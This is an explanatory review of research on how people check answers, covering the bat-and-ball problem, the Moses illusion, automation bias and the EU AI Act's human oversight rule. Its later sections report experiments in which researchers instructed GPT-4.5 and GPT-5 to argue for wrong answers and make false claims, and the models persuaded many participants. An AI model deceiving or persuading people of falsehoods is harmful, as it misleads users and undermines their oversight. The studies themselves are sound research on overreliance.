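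The high estimates depend on broad definitions. The 77 percent in Szaszi's study includes people who began with a line of reasoning that led to the right answer. Someone who starts by writing *x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10 has not been lured, but has certainly deliberated. The two-response studies avoid this problem by limiting people's time, but they can count practiced answers as intuitive when people solve several similar problems. Meyer's finding about time pressure is also evidence against the high estimates.

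There is therefore good evidence for De Neys's claim that some people answer correctly without first thinking of a wrong answer, but weaker evidence for his claim that most people who solve an unfamiliar problem do so by intuition. This matters for explaining why people do not check plausible answers, because people who never think of 10 cents have not shown that they would catch a wrong answer that did occur to them. A clearer test would give each person a single unfamiliar problem with a blank to fill in, and impose a deadline and memory load on a random half. If the two halves did almost equally well, most correct answers would be intuitive, but if nearly all of them came from the people with unlimited time, most solvers would need deliberation.

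## Experiments on checking other people's answers and statements

People who stick with 10 cents are defending their own answer. A reviewer has less reason to defend someone else's answer and may read it more critically. But a reviewer who also thought of 10 cents may take the other person's answer as confirmation.

### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

People's own arguments differ in quality from the arguments they hear from others, so it is hard to tell whether they judge the two by different standards. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, avoided this problem by having people judge one of their own arguments while believing it was a stranger's. They adapted the method from experiments on *choice blindness*, in which researchers secretly reverse a person's answer. In one such experiment, many people failed to notice the reversal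 and gave detailed reasons for a moral view they had just rejected.

The first experiment, with 237 Mechanical Turk workers, went as follows:

1. Participants solve five short logic problems. They choose one of five answers to each and write a reason for their choice.
2. The five problems come back. Next to their own earlier answer, participants now see a different answer with a reason for it, supposedly from another participant. They may change their answer.
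3. On four of the problems, the researchers have written the other person's reason themselves. It supports the correct answer if the participant was wrong, and the most common wrong answer if the participant was right.
4. On the remaining problem, the researchers swap the two. Participants see their own answer and reason as another person's, and read that they had given a different answer. This is the correct answer if they were really wrong, and the common wrong one if they were right.

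The researchers then described the swap and asked who had noticed it. Fifty-three percent said they had, though only about a third of them could say which problem it involved. The main analysis covers the 47 percent who had not noticed. In a second experiment, 174 people gave a quick answer, then had to justify it and could revise it before the swap. This time 54 percent did not notice.

| People who did not notice the swap | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
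|---|---|---|
| Rejected their own argument | 60 of 108 (56%) | 50 of 86 (58%) |
| Rejected it when it was invalid | 42 of 64 (66%) | 34 of 49 (69%) |
| Rejected it when it was valid | 18 of 44 (41%) | 16 of 37 (43%) |

People had been much less critical while writing these arguments. In the second experiment, when people had to justify their quick answers, only 17 percent of those who were wrong changed their answer, as did 13 percent of those who were right. The paper's discussion gives a figure of only 5 percent for the wrong answers that people rejected, which would make the contrast even larger. Seeing the problem again is unlikely to explain the later improvement, because people had already seen it again when they wrote their reasons and had done no better.

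However, besides changing the supposed author, the swap showed people a rival answer, and one of the two answers was always correct. In the two experiments, 66 and 69 percent of those who had originally been wrong ended up with the correct answer, compared with 59 and 57 percent of those who had originally been right. These figures are close to what we would see if people picked the better of two answers about six times in ten, regardless of the supposed author. To measure the effect of attributing the argument to a stranger, researchers would need another group that saw the same two answers with the argument correctly labeled as their own.

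Discover magazine raised another doubt. People who noticed the swap tended to be better at the logic problems, so excluding them may have left a group that was not paying much attention. Inattention can't be the whole explanation, because inattentive people would have rejected valid and invalid arguments about equally often. But the result came from the weaker half of the participants, and about two in five of those who had been right gave up their answer.

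### What people expect of others

How much reviewers check may also depend on how often they expect other people to be wrong. In *The Metacognitive Advantage of Deliberative Thinkers*, Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) gave the CRT to 86 students at Indiana University and asked them how others had done. Students who gave the lure on all three problems estimated that 75 percent of the others had solved all three. Students who solved all three estimated 38 percent, and the true figure was 19 percent.

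The students also guessed which answer most others had given to each problem. Nearly all of those who had given only lures guessed the lure, as did between 62 and 86 percent of those who had solved everything, depending on the problem. Solvers who guessed the lure would therefore know what mistake to look for in someone else's work, while a reviewer who had given the lure would not know there was a mistake.

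In two further experiments, Mata and colleagues showed people either the lures or the correct solutions after they had answered. Seeing the lures hardly affected those who had solved the problems. In the first of these experiments, their average confidence stayed at 8.0 on a nine-point scale. People who had given the lures reacted strongly to the correct solutions, and their estimate of how many others had solved all three problems fell from 70 to 35 percent. Thirty people who had only read the problems, and so had no mistake to excuse, lowered their estimates in the same way.

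In one of the experiments, people who had given the lures became more confident when they saw those lures again as "possible solutions." That group had only eight people, and the effect was no longer significant when the researchers included everyone who had answered all three problems incorrectly. This is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect if people treat a stranger's answer of 10 cents as support for their own.

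These experiments measured people's estimates and confidence. *Reasoning about others' reasoning* (Mata, Fiedler and colleagues, 2013) tested error detection more directly by asking people to examine the same answers, either with or without being told that they came from other people. Being told this helped only people with a *bias blind spot*, who believe that others are more prone to bias than they are. They thought harder about the answers and found more of the errors, while people without this belief tended to do worse.

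Like solvers, reviewers can sense that something is wrong without knowing what it is. Janssen, Velinga and colleagues (2021), in *Recognizing biased reasoning*, had 159 people solve problems and evaluate other people's decisions in short stories. Their confidence dropped when the reasoning was biased, whether it was their own or someone else's. Response times were a less reliable sign of doubt in the stories.

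Mata (2019), in *Conflict detection and social perception*, found that people who had considered a second answer were less likely to think that others shared their own answer. A reviewer who never thought of an alternative has little reason to expect disagreement or look for it.

### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two," although they know that Noah built the ark. In this *Moses illusion*, people miss a mistake in someone else's question, even though they have no argument of their own to defend.

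Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the Moses illusion in 1981. According to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020), Erickson and Mattson told participants that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer. Participants still answered 52.3 percent of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong, despite knowing the relevant facts. When the questions were turned into statements that began with the wrong name, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark," and participants were asked whether they were true, the error rate fell to 26.5 percent. Putting the name first may have drawn attention to it, but judging a statement may also have made participants more careful than giving a number.

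Erickson and Mattson also varied the wrong name in the question. People missed the error more often when the wrong name was closer in meaning to the right one, and nobody missed it when the question said that Nixon took the animals on the ark. For the names that did fool people, Speckmann and Unkelbach again give an error rate of 52.3 percent, but a table of early experiments in Buttner (2002) lists rates of 33 to 36 percent for this study.

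Reder and Kusbit tested whether people notice the wrong name but answer anyway because they assume that the questioner meant Noah. They told some participants to ignore small errors and others to take every question literally and reply "can't say" to faulty ones. The literal task was harder, though it should have been easier if people had noticed the errors and politely overlooked them. Participants told to take the questions literally still missed between 32 and 35 percent of the errors.

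Speckmann and Unkelbach made the errors easier to report by offering "can't say" as an answer to every question. They told participants that some questions could not be answered and that "can't say" was the right response to those. Each person saw 20 faulty questions and 20 sound ones. In the third experiment, some participants also won money for each correct answer and lost the same amount for each wrong one.

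| Participants | Won or lost per question | Faulty questions answered as if sound, of 20 | Faulty questions flagged, of 20 | Sound questions wrongly flagged, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 students | Nothing | 9.7 | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| 200 online workers | Nothing | 10.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 315 students, in three groups | Nothing | 9.6 | 8.0 | 2.2 |
| | 15 cents | 8.9 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| | 30 cents | 8.1 | 8.9 | 2.2 |

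People who had been told to expect errors still missed about half of them. Everyone in these experiments was warned, so they don't measure how much the warning helped. Lack of knowledge explains very little of the failure to notice errors. The online workers later answered direct questions, such as which biblical figure took the animals on the ark. When Speckmann and Unkelbach counted only the questions whose facts a person knew, the error rate fell from 54 to 52 percent.

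Students who could win or lose 30 cents per question made 16 percent fewer of these errors than students with nothing at stake, but they did not give significantly more correct answers. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested payment again with another 298 students and concluded that its effect was small. Large bonuses also produced a modest gain on the CRT.

Reder and Cleeremans explained the illusion by *partial matching*, in which people compare only some parts of a question with what they remember and answer if enough of them fit. Moses is a biblical figure, and the ark and the animals belong to the story, so people answer the question. Nixon does not fit closely enough. Partial matching is much like approximate checking in the bat-and-ball problem.

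### Reading ease and the Moses question

Hard-to-read print may also help people notice the wrong name. In an experiment by Song and Schwarz, described in *The Moses illusion*, people who read the questions in a difficult font gave fewer wrong answers to the faulty question, but also fewer correct answers to a question with no error. The font seems to have made people less willing to give the first answer they thought of, whether it was right or wrong. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious like this will catch more errors but also reject more good work.

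It is unclear how reliable this result is. Speckmann and Unkelbach cite only the original experiment for it. They also mention an experiment in which a fishy smell, meant to arouse suspicion, reduced the Moses illusion. The similar claim about CRT scores did not replicate. Noticing a wrong word takes no calculation, so the Moses result could still hold, but it needs a large replication.

### Disagreement and near fits

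Trouche's participants were critical of an argument when it contradicted the answer they believed they had given. Trouche and colleagues attribute the extra scrutiny to this disagreement, and they expect people to be lenient with a stranger's argument if they agree with its conclusion. Research on *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, supports this explanation. *Can cognitive psychological research on reasoning enhance the discussion around moral judgments?* reports that people usually reason about an argument only when they find its conclusion unbelievable. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* reports that people also rate everyday arguments more highly when they share the attitude behind them.

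Distrust of the author may matter less than disagreement with the conclusion. Mercier and Sperber (2019) expect people to put more effort into understanding someone they respect, but to reach the same verdict for a given amount of effort. For example, a competent audience finds a mathematical proof equally convincing whether it comes from a scoundrel or an honest person. Mercier and two colleagues gave people equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources, and the source did not seem to change how people evaluated the arguments.

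A second reader who questions an answer only when it differs from their own will often miss a lure, because the same wrong answer occurs to both people. In the pooled CRT studies, 68 percent of people got the bat-and-ball problem wrong. Suppose a second person from the same population works out an answer and accepts the first person's answer if the two match. If the answers differ, they always settle on the correct one. If every wrong answer is 10 cents, both people will be wrong 0.68 × 0.68 ≈ 46 percent of the time, and nobody will notice. Review therefore removes only about a third of the errors. If people made unrelated mistakes instead, their wrong answers would rarely match, and the reviewer would question nearly all the errors.

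A reviewer who thinks the ball costs 10 cents will also examine the correct answer more critically than the wrong one. This does less harm if the correct answer comes with a good argument. Trouche and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who saw arguments for the correct answers to CRT problems were generally convinced. An answer without an argument is much less convincing. Meyer and Frederick asked people to consider $5, the correct answer in their version of the problem, and most still got it wrong.

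Readers see nothing to disagree with in the Moses question. They remember two animals of each kind, and the question seems to be about the story they know, so they never compare the name with what they remember. Knowing the subject well helps somewhat. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) noted that readers often accept a reference to the Atlantic as the largest ocean and later show that they know it is the Pacific. They asked whether people still miss such errors in their own field. According to Speckmann and Unkelbach's summary, experts miss fewer of them than other readers do.

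## Experiments in which an AI assistant gives wrong answers

An AI assistant gives people a ready-made answer, usually with a fluent explanation, and often before they have settled on their own. If that answer is the lure, it may match what they were already thinking. The experiments on reviewing suggest that people seldom question an answer they agree with.

In 1996, the psychologists Mosier and Skitka described a similar problem with automated aids, which they called *automation bias*. It includes errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. *Overreliance* on an assistant means accepting its wrong output.

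Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School added a third term, *cognitive surrender*, for adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands over one step and keeps control of the rest. Someone who sets up the equation for the bat-and-ball problem and uses a calculator to divide 0.10 by 2 has offloaded a step, while someone who copies a chatbot's answer without reading the problem has surrendered. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a paper on how students learn mathematics, uses the same contrast to explain why students retained less knowledge when they used generative AI but not when they used calculators.

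Researchers can measure overreliance by comparing a person's answer with the correct one. Cognitive surrender is harder to establish because it depends on how closely the person looked at the output, which researchers cannot tell from the answer.

### The CRT with a chatbot

The preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes experiments in which participants typed answers to seven CRT problems. Some had a chat window next to each problem, connected to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They could ask it anything or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the lure, chosen at random for each problem, with a short explanation. The participants did not know that about half of its answers were wrong.

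The researchers had to plant the errors because language models had long been able to solve such problems. Du reported in *Machine vs. human, who makes a better judgment on innovation?* (2023) that GPT-3.5 answered the bat-and-ball problem correctly by setting up an equation. The experiments therefore measure what people do when an assistant is wrong, not how often assistants are wrong. The planted errors were also unusual because they were easy to check with a line of arithmetic but were the same errors that people make on their own. A less intuitive wrong answer, such as 37 cents for the ball, would probably have fooled fewer people.

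In the first study, which took place in a laboratory, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chat window. Those with the window consulted it on just over half of the problems.

| | No assistant | Assistant set to be right | Assistant set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all problems | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Problems on which people consulted it | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer after consulting it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

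People noticed some of the errors, since they rejected 20.2 percent of the wrong answers they received and only 7.3 percent of the right ones, but they still accepted most of the wrong answers. Access to the assistant also raised their average confidence in their answers from 65.3 to 77.0 percent. People who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

### How much harm the wrong answers did

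People working alone got 54 percent of the problems wrong, and the lure is by far the most common wrong answer to such problems. Many of those who accepted the lure from the assistant would therefore have given it anyway.

The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent allows for this, because Shaw and Nave assigned people to the two groups at random. But it averages over all the problems, including those on which people never opened the chat. If having the assistant available makes no difference until someone consults it, the whole effect must come from the problems on which people did. The effect per consultation is then:

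- Wrong answers: (45.8 − 31.5) / 0.528 ≈ 27 points lost
- Right answers: (71.0 − 45.8) / 0.544 ≈ 46 points gained

People do not seem to have saved the assistant for problems they found especially hard. After consulting an assistant that was right, they answered correctly about 93 percent of the time. Subtracting the 46-point gain leaves about 46 percent, which is an estimate of how they would have done on the same problems without help. After consulting an assistant that was wrong, at most 20 percent were correct, since only people who rejected its answer could be right. Adding back the 27-point loss gives at most 47 percent. Both figures are close to the 45.8 percent scored by people working alone.

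When people asked the assistant for an answer and it was wrong, they accepted it about 80 times out of 100. They would have been wrong without help on about 53 of those 100 problems. On about 27, the assistant led them to a wrong answer when they would otherwise have been right, so about a third of the overreliance did damage.

The estimate would be off if people tried less hard on every problem because help was available, or if an explanation of one problem helped them with the next. The second study offers a partial test. Shaw and Nave called the 170 participants who consulted the assistant once or never "Independents". With no time limit, they solved 51.5 percent of the problems, compared with 46.9 percent for the whole sample on problems without the assistant, and the difference was not significant. Having the chat window in view does not seem to have made them try less hard. But they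 had chosen to do without the assistant and reported less trust in AI than the others, so people who used it more may have reacted differently.

It is also unclear whether following the assistant was a mistake, given what people knew. Someone who solves 46 percent of such problems alone would do slightly better by copying an assistant that is right half the time. Averaged over right and wrong answers, people with the assistant solved about 51 percent, five points more than people without it. If *e* is the share of problems on which the assistant is wrong and people behave the same way whatever that share is, their accuracy is 71.0 − 39.5*e* percent. It falls to the unaided 45.8 percent when

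*e* = (71.0 − 45.8) / 39.5 ≈ 0.64.

So the assistant would have had to be wrong on almost two-thirds of the problems before people were better off without it.

These results look worse if people are there to catch the assistant's errors. Suppose an assistant is right 95 percent of the time and people reject its answers at the rates in the first study. Of 1,000 answers, they would reject about 69 of the 950 right ones and about 10 of the 50 wrong ones. They would spoil 69 correct answers to repair at most 10 errors, and would do better to accept everything. This is only an illustration, because people might well reject fewer answers from a more accurate assistant. But it shows that a reviewer of mostly correct output has to be very good at recognizing correct answers as well as wrong ones.

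### Time pressure, money and feedback

In the second study, some of the 485 people had only 30 seconds per problem. In the third, some of the 450 people earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had been right. In both studies, everyone could use the assistant on all but one problem, which served as the unaided baseline. The middle columns of the table cover people who consulted the assistant at least twice.

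| Condition | Correct without assistant | Regular users, assistant right | Regular users, assistant wrong | Wrong answers followed after consulting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% | 74.6% |
| 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% | 72.3% |
| No money or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% | 80.0% |
| Money and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% | 57.7% |

Time pressure did not make people rely more on the assistant, though Shaw and Nave had expected it to. People under time pressure used it on 49.9 percent of problems, compared with 53.9 percent for people without it, and followed its wrong answers about as often. Time pressure lowered accuracy with and without the assistant. Some of the drop occurred because running out of time counted as a wrong answer, and the 30 seconds had to cover typing a question and reading the reply. Even so, hurried people who used the assistant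 when it was right did much better than unhurried people working alone.

Money and feedback together had a much larger effect. People rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong answers they received instead of 20.0 percent. They also followed correct answers slightly more often, 92.2 percent of the time instead of 87.6 percent, so they had become better at telling correct answers from wrong ones and not merely more suspicious of the assistant.

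People in the ordinary condition accepted about 22 more of every 100 wrong answers than similar people who had a reason to look closely. This difference is the paper's best evidence that people accept wrong answers they could have caught. The 58 in every 100 that people accepted even with money at stake are harder to interpret. People may not have checked these answers, or they may have checked and still been fooled.

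Shaw and Nave count all such cases as cognitive surrender. Across the three studies and a small online repeat of the first, when people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2 percent of the time, rejected its answer and found the right one 19.7 percent of the time, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong 7.1 percent of the time. But some of those who followed it may have checked its answer too loosely or, like Carol, found the error but had no better answer. Shaw and Nave count these people with Ben, who never checks. Recording people as they think aloud while using the assistant would show how many of each kind there are.

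The effects of money and feedback also can't be separated in this design. In the experiments without AI, a very large bonus raised CRT scores by about ten points, and feedback alone had no significant effect on average. Here the two together raised unaided accuracy by 22 points. Perhaps people need both a reason to try harder and some sign that their usual way of answering isn't working.

By one measure, the assistant's errors did more harm when participants were motivated with money and feedback. Among all participants, including those who rarely consulted it, a wrong assistant lowered accuracy from 42.4 to 30.7 percent in the ordinary condition, a loss of about 12 points. With money and feedback, accuracy fell from 64.2 to 45.5 percent, a loss of about 19 points, because participants could solve more problems on their own and so had more correct answers to lose.

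The third study also asked people how confident they were after each problem. Average confidence was 82.2 percent with the assistant and 77.5 percent without it, and confidence was no lower on problems where the assistant was wrong. An assistant that confirms the lure may reduce the slight doubt people tend to feel about it when they work alone. This is uncertain, because the average includes problems on which people never asked for help. Confidence still somewhat predicted accuracy, since a person who was ten points more confident had 22 percent higher odds of being right.

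### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A person who doubts an answer and cannot find a better one can decline to answer. The CRT experiments did not measure this, so Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. People could leave the answer blank or write that they did not know.

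The researchers asked about details that people rarely write about online and used a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong. Stronger models answered many of the questions correctly. In the first experiment, people without the assistant declined to answer 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for people who could consult it. The assistant had failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers saved in advance. This time, the rates were 44 percent without the assistant and 3 percent with it.

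In the other three experiments, half of the participants won 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither won nor lost anything if they declined. In the last experiment, the assistant's answer appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
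| AI on request | None | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | 10 cents | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, with reminders of the stakes | None | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | 10 cents | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer always shown | None | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | 10 cents | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When nothing was at stake, the share of correct answers fell by more than half. It would have stayed the same if the assistant had only replaced "I don't know" with wrong guesses, so people must also have given up answers that they knew or would have guessed correctly. Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it.

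With these stakes, declining a question loses nothing, and answering pays only if a person is more likely to be right than wrong. In the last experiment, people without AI got 27 percent of questions right and 34 percent wrong, losing an average of 0.7 cents per question. Those who saw the assistant's answer got 14 percent right and 79 percent wrong, losing an average of 6.5 cents per question.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline to answer more often, and that the assistant would weaken this effect. Money had a small effect on how often people declined, but the effect was about the same with and without the assistant in all three experiments. Money more clearly affected how people used the assistant. In the two experiments where they had to ask for its answer, they asked on about 4.9 and 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.4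 and 5.3 when it was not. People also gave more correct answers in all three experiments when money was at stake.

Nobody had told the participants that the assistant was usually wrong, so its errors don't rule out sensible delegation, although the researchers argue that they do. A person who thinks an assistant knows about films, and has no way to check, has good reason to repeat its answer. With 10 cents at stake, people with AI rated their confidence at 73.5, well above the 50 percent at which answering starts to pay, so their choice to answer was consistent with their confidence. Their mistake was overconfidence, as it was for the people who saw no way to get the bat-and-ball problem wrong.

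The film questions also differ from the CRT, where people can check an answer against the problem. Someone given the wrong color for a uniform can only search their memory, and if they remember nothing, careful thought won't help. The film experiments therefore reveal little about whether people skip checks they could make. They do show that people treat a fluent answer as knowledge, even when they would have admitted ignorance without it. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested an assistant that is usually right. With such an assistant, having fewer people decline to answer would mostly be an improvement.

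### Learning how reliable an assistant is

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who use the same assistant repeatedly learn when to doubt it. Participants first answered 30 difficult questions with two options each, mostly on physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. Each conversation lasted up to five minutes, and participants could then change their answer.

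In the first four conversations, the assistant established a track record by arguing for the correct answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The instructions warned participants that the assistant might not always be correct and asked them to think critically.

The third experiment, with 420 students, is the most useful for judging overreliance. For the fifth conversation, the researchers picked the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average, and had the assistant argue for the wrong answer. Anyone who agreed with the assistant had therefore given up a correct answer. This removes the main difficulty with the CRT figures, which is that many people would have given the lure without the assistant. In half of the conditions, students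 learned the correct answer after each conversation. For some students, the researchers replaced the conversation with a one-line message that named an answer without defending it.

| How the assistant gave its answer | Correct answer revealed after each question? | Switched to the wrong answer, assistant right four times before | Switched to the wrong answer, assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
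| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line message | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line message | No | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, students followed an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row 48 percent of the time and one that had been right 38 percent of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, the last question was one that people were unsure about. They adopted the assistant's answer 90 percent of the time if it had always been right and 89 percent of the time if it had always been wrong.

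They were partly aware of the problem. When Jones and colleagues asked people in that earlier experiment how often the assistant had made incorrect statements, those with the unreliable assistant rated it 4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for the reliable one. Like many people who answer 10 cents, they sensed that something was wrong but did not act on it.

Feedback cut the unreliable assistant's success in getting people to believe a wrong answer from 48 to 21 percent, but raised the reliable assistant's from 38 to 67 percent. People who had seen the assistant proved right four times were more willing to believe it the fifth time, when it was wrong. Feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants, but their assistant was wrong about half the time. The top row of the table is the closer comparison for an assistant that is nearly always right, and it suggests that accurate feedback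 can make people less likely to catch a rare error. That trade-off may be worthwhile, because the same trust leads people to accept many correct answers.

The experiment also gives a rough check on the harm estimated from the CRT. When Shaw and Nave's participants consulted an assistant that gave wrong answers on problems they would have solved alone, they got at least 57 percent of those problems wrong (27 out of at most 47). Without feedback, Jones's students gave up 38 to 48 percent of their most confident correct answers after a conversation with the assistant. The two results are similar in size, although the conditions differed. Jones's students had already committed to an answer, which should make them harder to mislead than people who ask for help before answering, but Jones's assistant also tried harder to persuade.

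An answer with an argument was far more persuasive than an answer alone. Students switched answers 42 percent of the time after a conversation and 17 percent after a one-line message. Explanations gave students something to check and helped them somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones, but also made wrong answers more convincing. In the first four conversations without feedback, students who disagreed with the assistant adopted its answer 81 percent of the time when it was right and 48 percent when it was wrong. With one-line messages, the figures were 25 and 32 percent.

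Users of ordinary assistants may be safer than these students, because OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the model in the first three experiments, was instructed to persuade people of falsehoods. However, those instructions do not fully explain its success. When the model had to defend a wrong answer, it abandoned it in about 8 percent of conversations, mostly on a few questions where the wrong answer was hard to defend, such as a sourdough version of the lily-pad problem.

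### Advice from a machine and from a person

None of Shaw and Nave's participants received the lure from another person, so their results cannot show whether people trust AI more than they trust other people. In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues had some participants talk to GPT-5 and others talk to a fellow participant who had been assigned an answer to defend. Everyone received feedback.

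People ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83 percent of conversations and with the human advisers in 65 percent. In the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, GPT-5 persuaded 83 percent of the people who had disagreed with it, compared with 50 percent for the human advisers. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded people of a wrong answer 63 percent of the time, and the human advisers did so 33 percent of the time.

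The researchers did not tell participants whether the adviser was a person or a machine. Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 recognized it as an AI system. Among those who talked to a person, guesses about the adviser were no better than chance, and those who believed it was AI were about as likely to be persuaded as the others. The results therefore do not establish that people trust machines more than they trust each other.

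The arguments differed more. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59 percent of its conversations, compared with 13 percent for the human advisers. The humans were ordinary participants who often knew little about the question. Even when defending the correct answer, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, while GPT-5 did so in about 5 percent. The experiment therefore compares a fluent, knowledgeable adviser with a less capable one. A human expert who argued as well as GPT-5 might have been just as persuasive.

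A good track record seemed to count for more when the adviser was a machine. On the last question, people agreed with GPT-5 in 90 percent of cases if it had been right four times before, and in 55 percent if it had been right only twice. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 percent. People may expect a machine to be more consistent than a person, or the human advisers may have explained even their correct answers too poorly to build trust.

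### Who follows wrong answers

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test were less likely to. In the first study, an increase of one standard deviation in trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by 3.5, while the same increase in the reasoning score multiplied them by 0.23. If someone with average scores followed 80 percent of the wrong answers, someone one standard deviation higher in trust would follow about 93 percent, and someone one standard deviation higher in reasoning would follow about 48 percent.

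These associations are weaker evidence than they appear. People rated their trust in AI after solving the problems, so relying on the assistant may have led them to report more trust. Reasoning ability may protect people simply because it lets them solve the problems themselves and notice when the assistant's answer differs from theirs. In the second study, the reasoning score did not predict how often people followed the assistant's answers, but that analysis combined right and wrong answers.

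*Need for cognition* is a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. It did not reliably predict who followed wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's first study, but it did when they pooled all three of their studies. In the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be persuaded. That difference is small, and the questionnaire would be a poor way to choose people to check an assistant's work.

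Confidence in their own answer also helped people resist wrong advice. Pooling their four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that an AI adviser would persuade 82 percent of people who had the right answer but were only 50 percent sure of it, and 60 percent of those who were 90 percent sure. Confidence made less difference among people who had the wrong answer. Wrong advice is therefore least likely to persuade people who know the subject well enough to be sure, although they also need advice least.

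All of these participants were students or online workers answering questions that had no consequences outside the experiment. Professionals know their field better and answer for their mistakes, but they also use the same tools every day, which could make them more trusting. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 observational study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies as evidence that regular reliance on AI can weaken doctors' performance without it. Losing skill could also make wrong recommendations harder to spot, but the study does not show whether it does. To measure how often doctors accept AI errors, an experiment would need to give them right or wrong recommendations at random for the same cases, and have a third group work unaided to show how many would have made the same mistake alone.

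## Tests of ways to make human review of AI output work

The European Union's AI Act relies on people to catch the errors of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the rule as amended in July 2026, companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

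- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities can skip this step where the law considers it disproportionate.

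Article 14 does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, it would have covered stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, is now 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

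Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the AI Act names, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming it. The Act's article on human oversight sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. It requires only that they be able to remain aware of the bias, and the evidence that awareness helps is mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings made people less likely to take on an AI system's biases. But a preprint by Puppart and Aru, listed in *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, reports that a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce overreliance.

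*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that organizations should test whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to judge AI output for themselves, rather than treat a reviewer's presence as proof of control.

### One reviewer and 1,000 answers

In Shaw and Nave's third study, participants without money or feedback overrode 20.0 percent of a chatbot's wrong answers and 12.4 percent of its right ones. With both, they overrode 42.3 percent of the wrong answers and 7.8 percent of the right ones. If a reviewer overrode answers at these rates and an AI system gave 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, the reviewer would override about 20 wrong answers and 112 right ones without money or feedback, and about 42 wrong answers and 70 right ones with both.

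| | No money or feedback | Money and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers overridden, of 100 | 20 | 42 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 80 | 58 |
| Right answers overridden, of 900 | 112 | 70 |
| Share of all overrides that were justified | 15% | 38% |

If every override of a right answer replaces it with a wrong one, the ordinary reviewer turns 100 errors into 192 (80 + 112). The reviewer with money and feedback ends up with 128, which is still worse than no review. It is better if an override only sends the answer back for a second look, because the 112 or 70 mistaken objections then take time but don't add errors.

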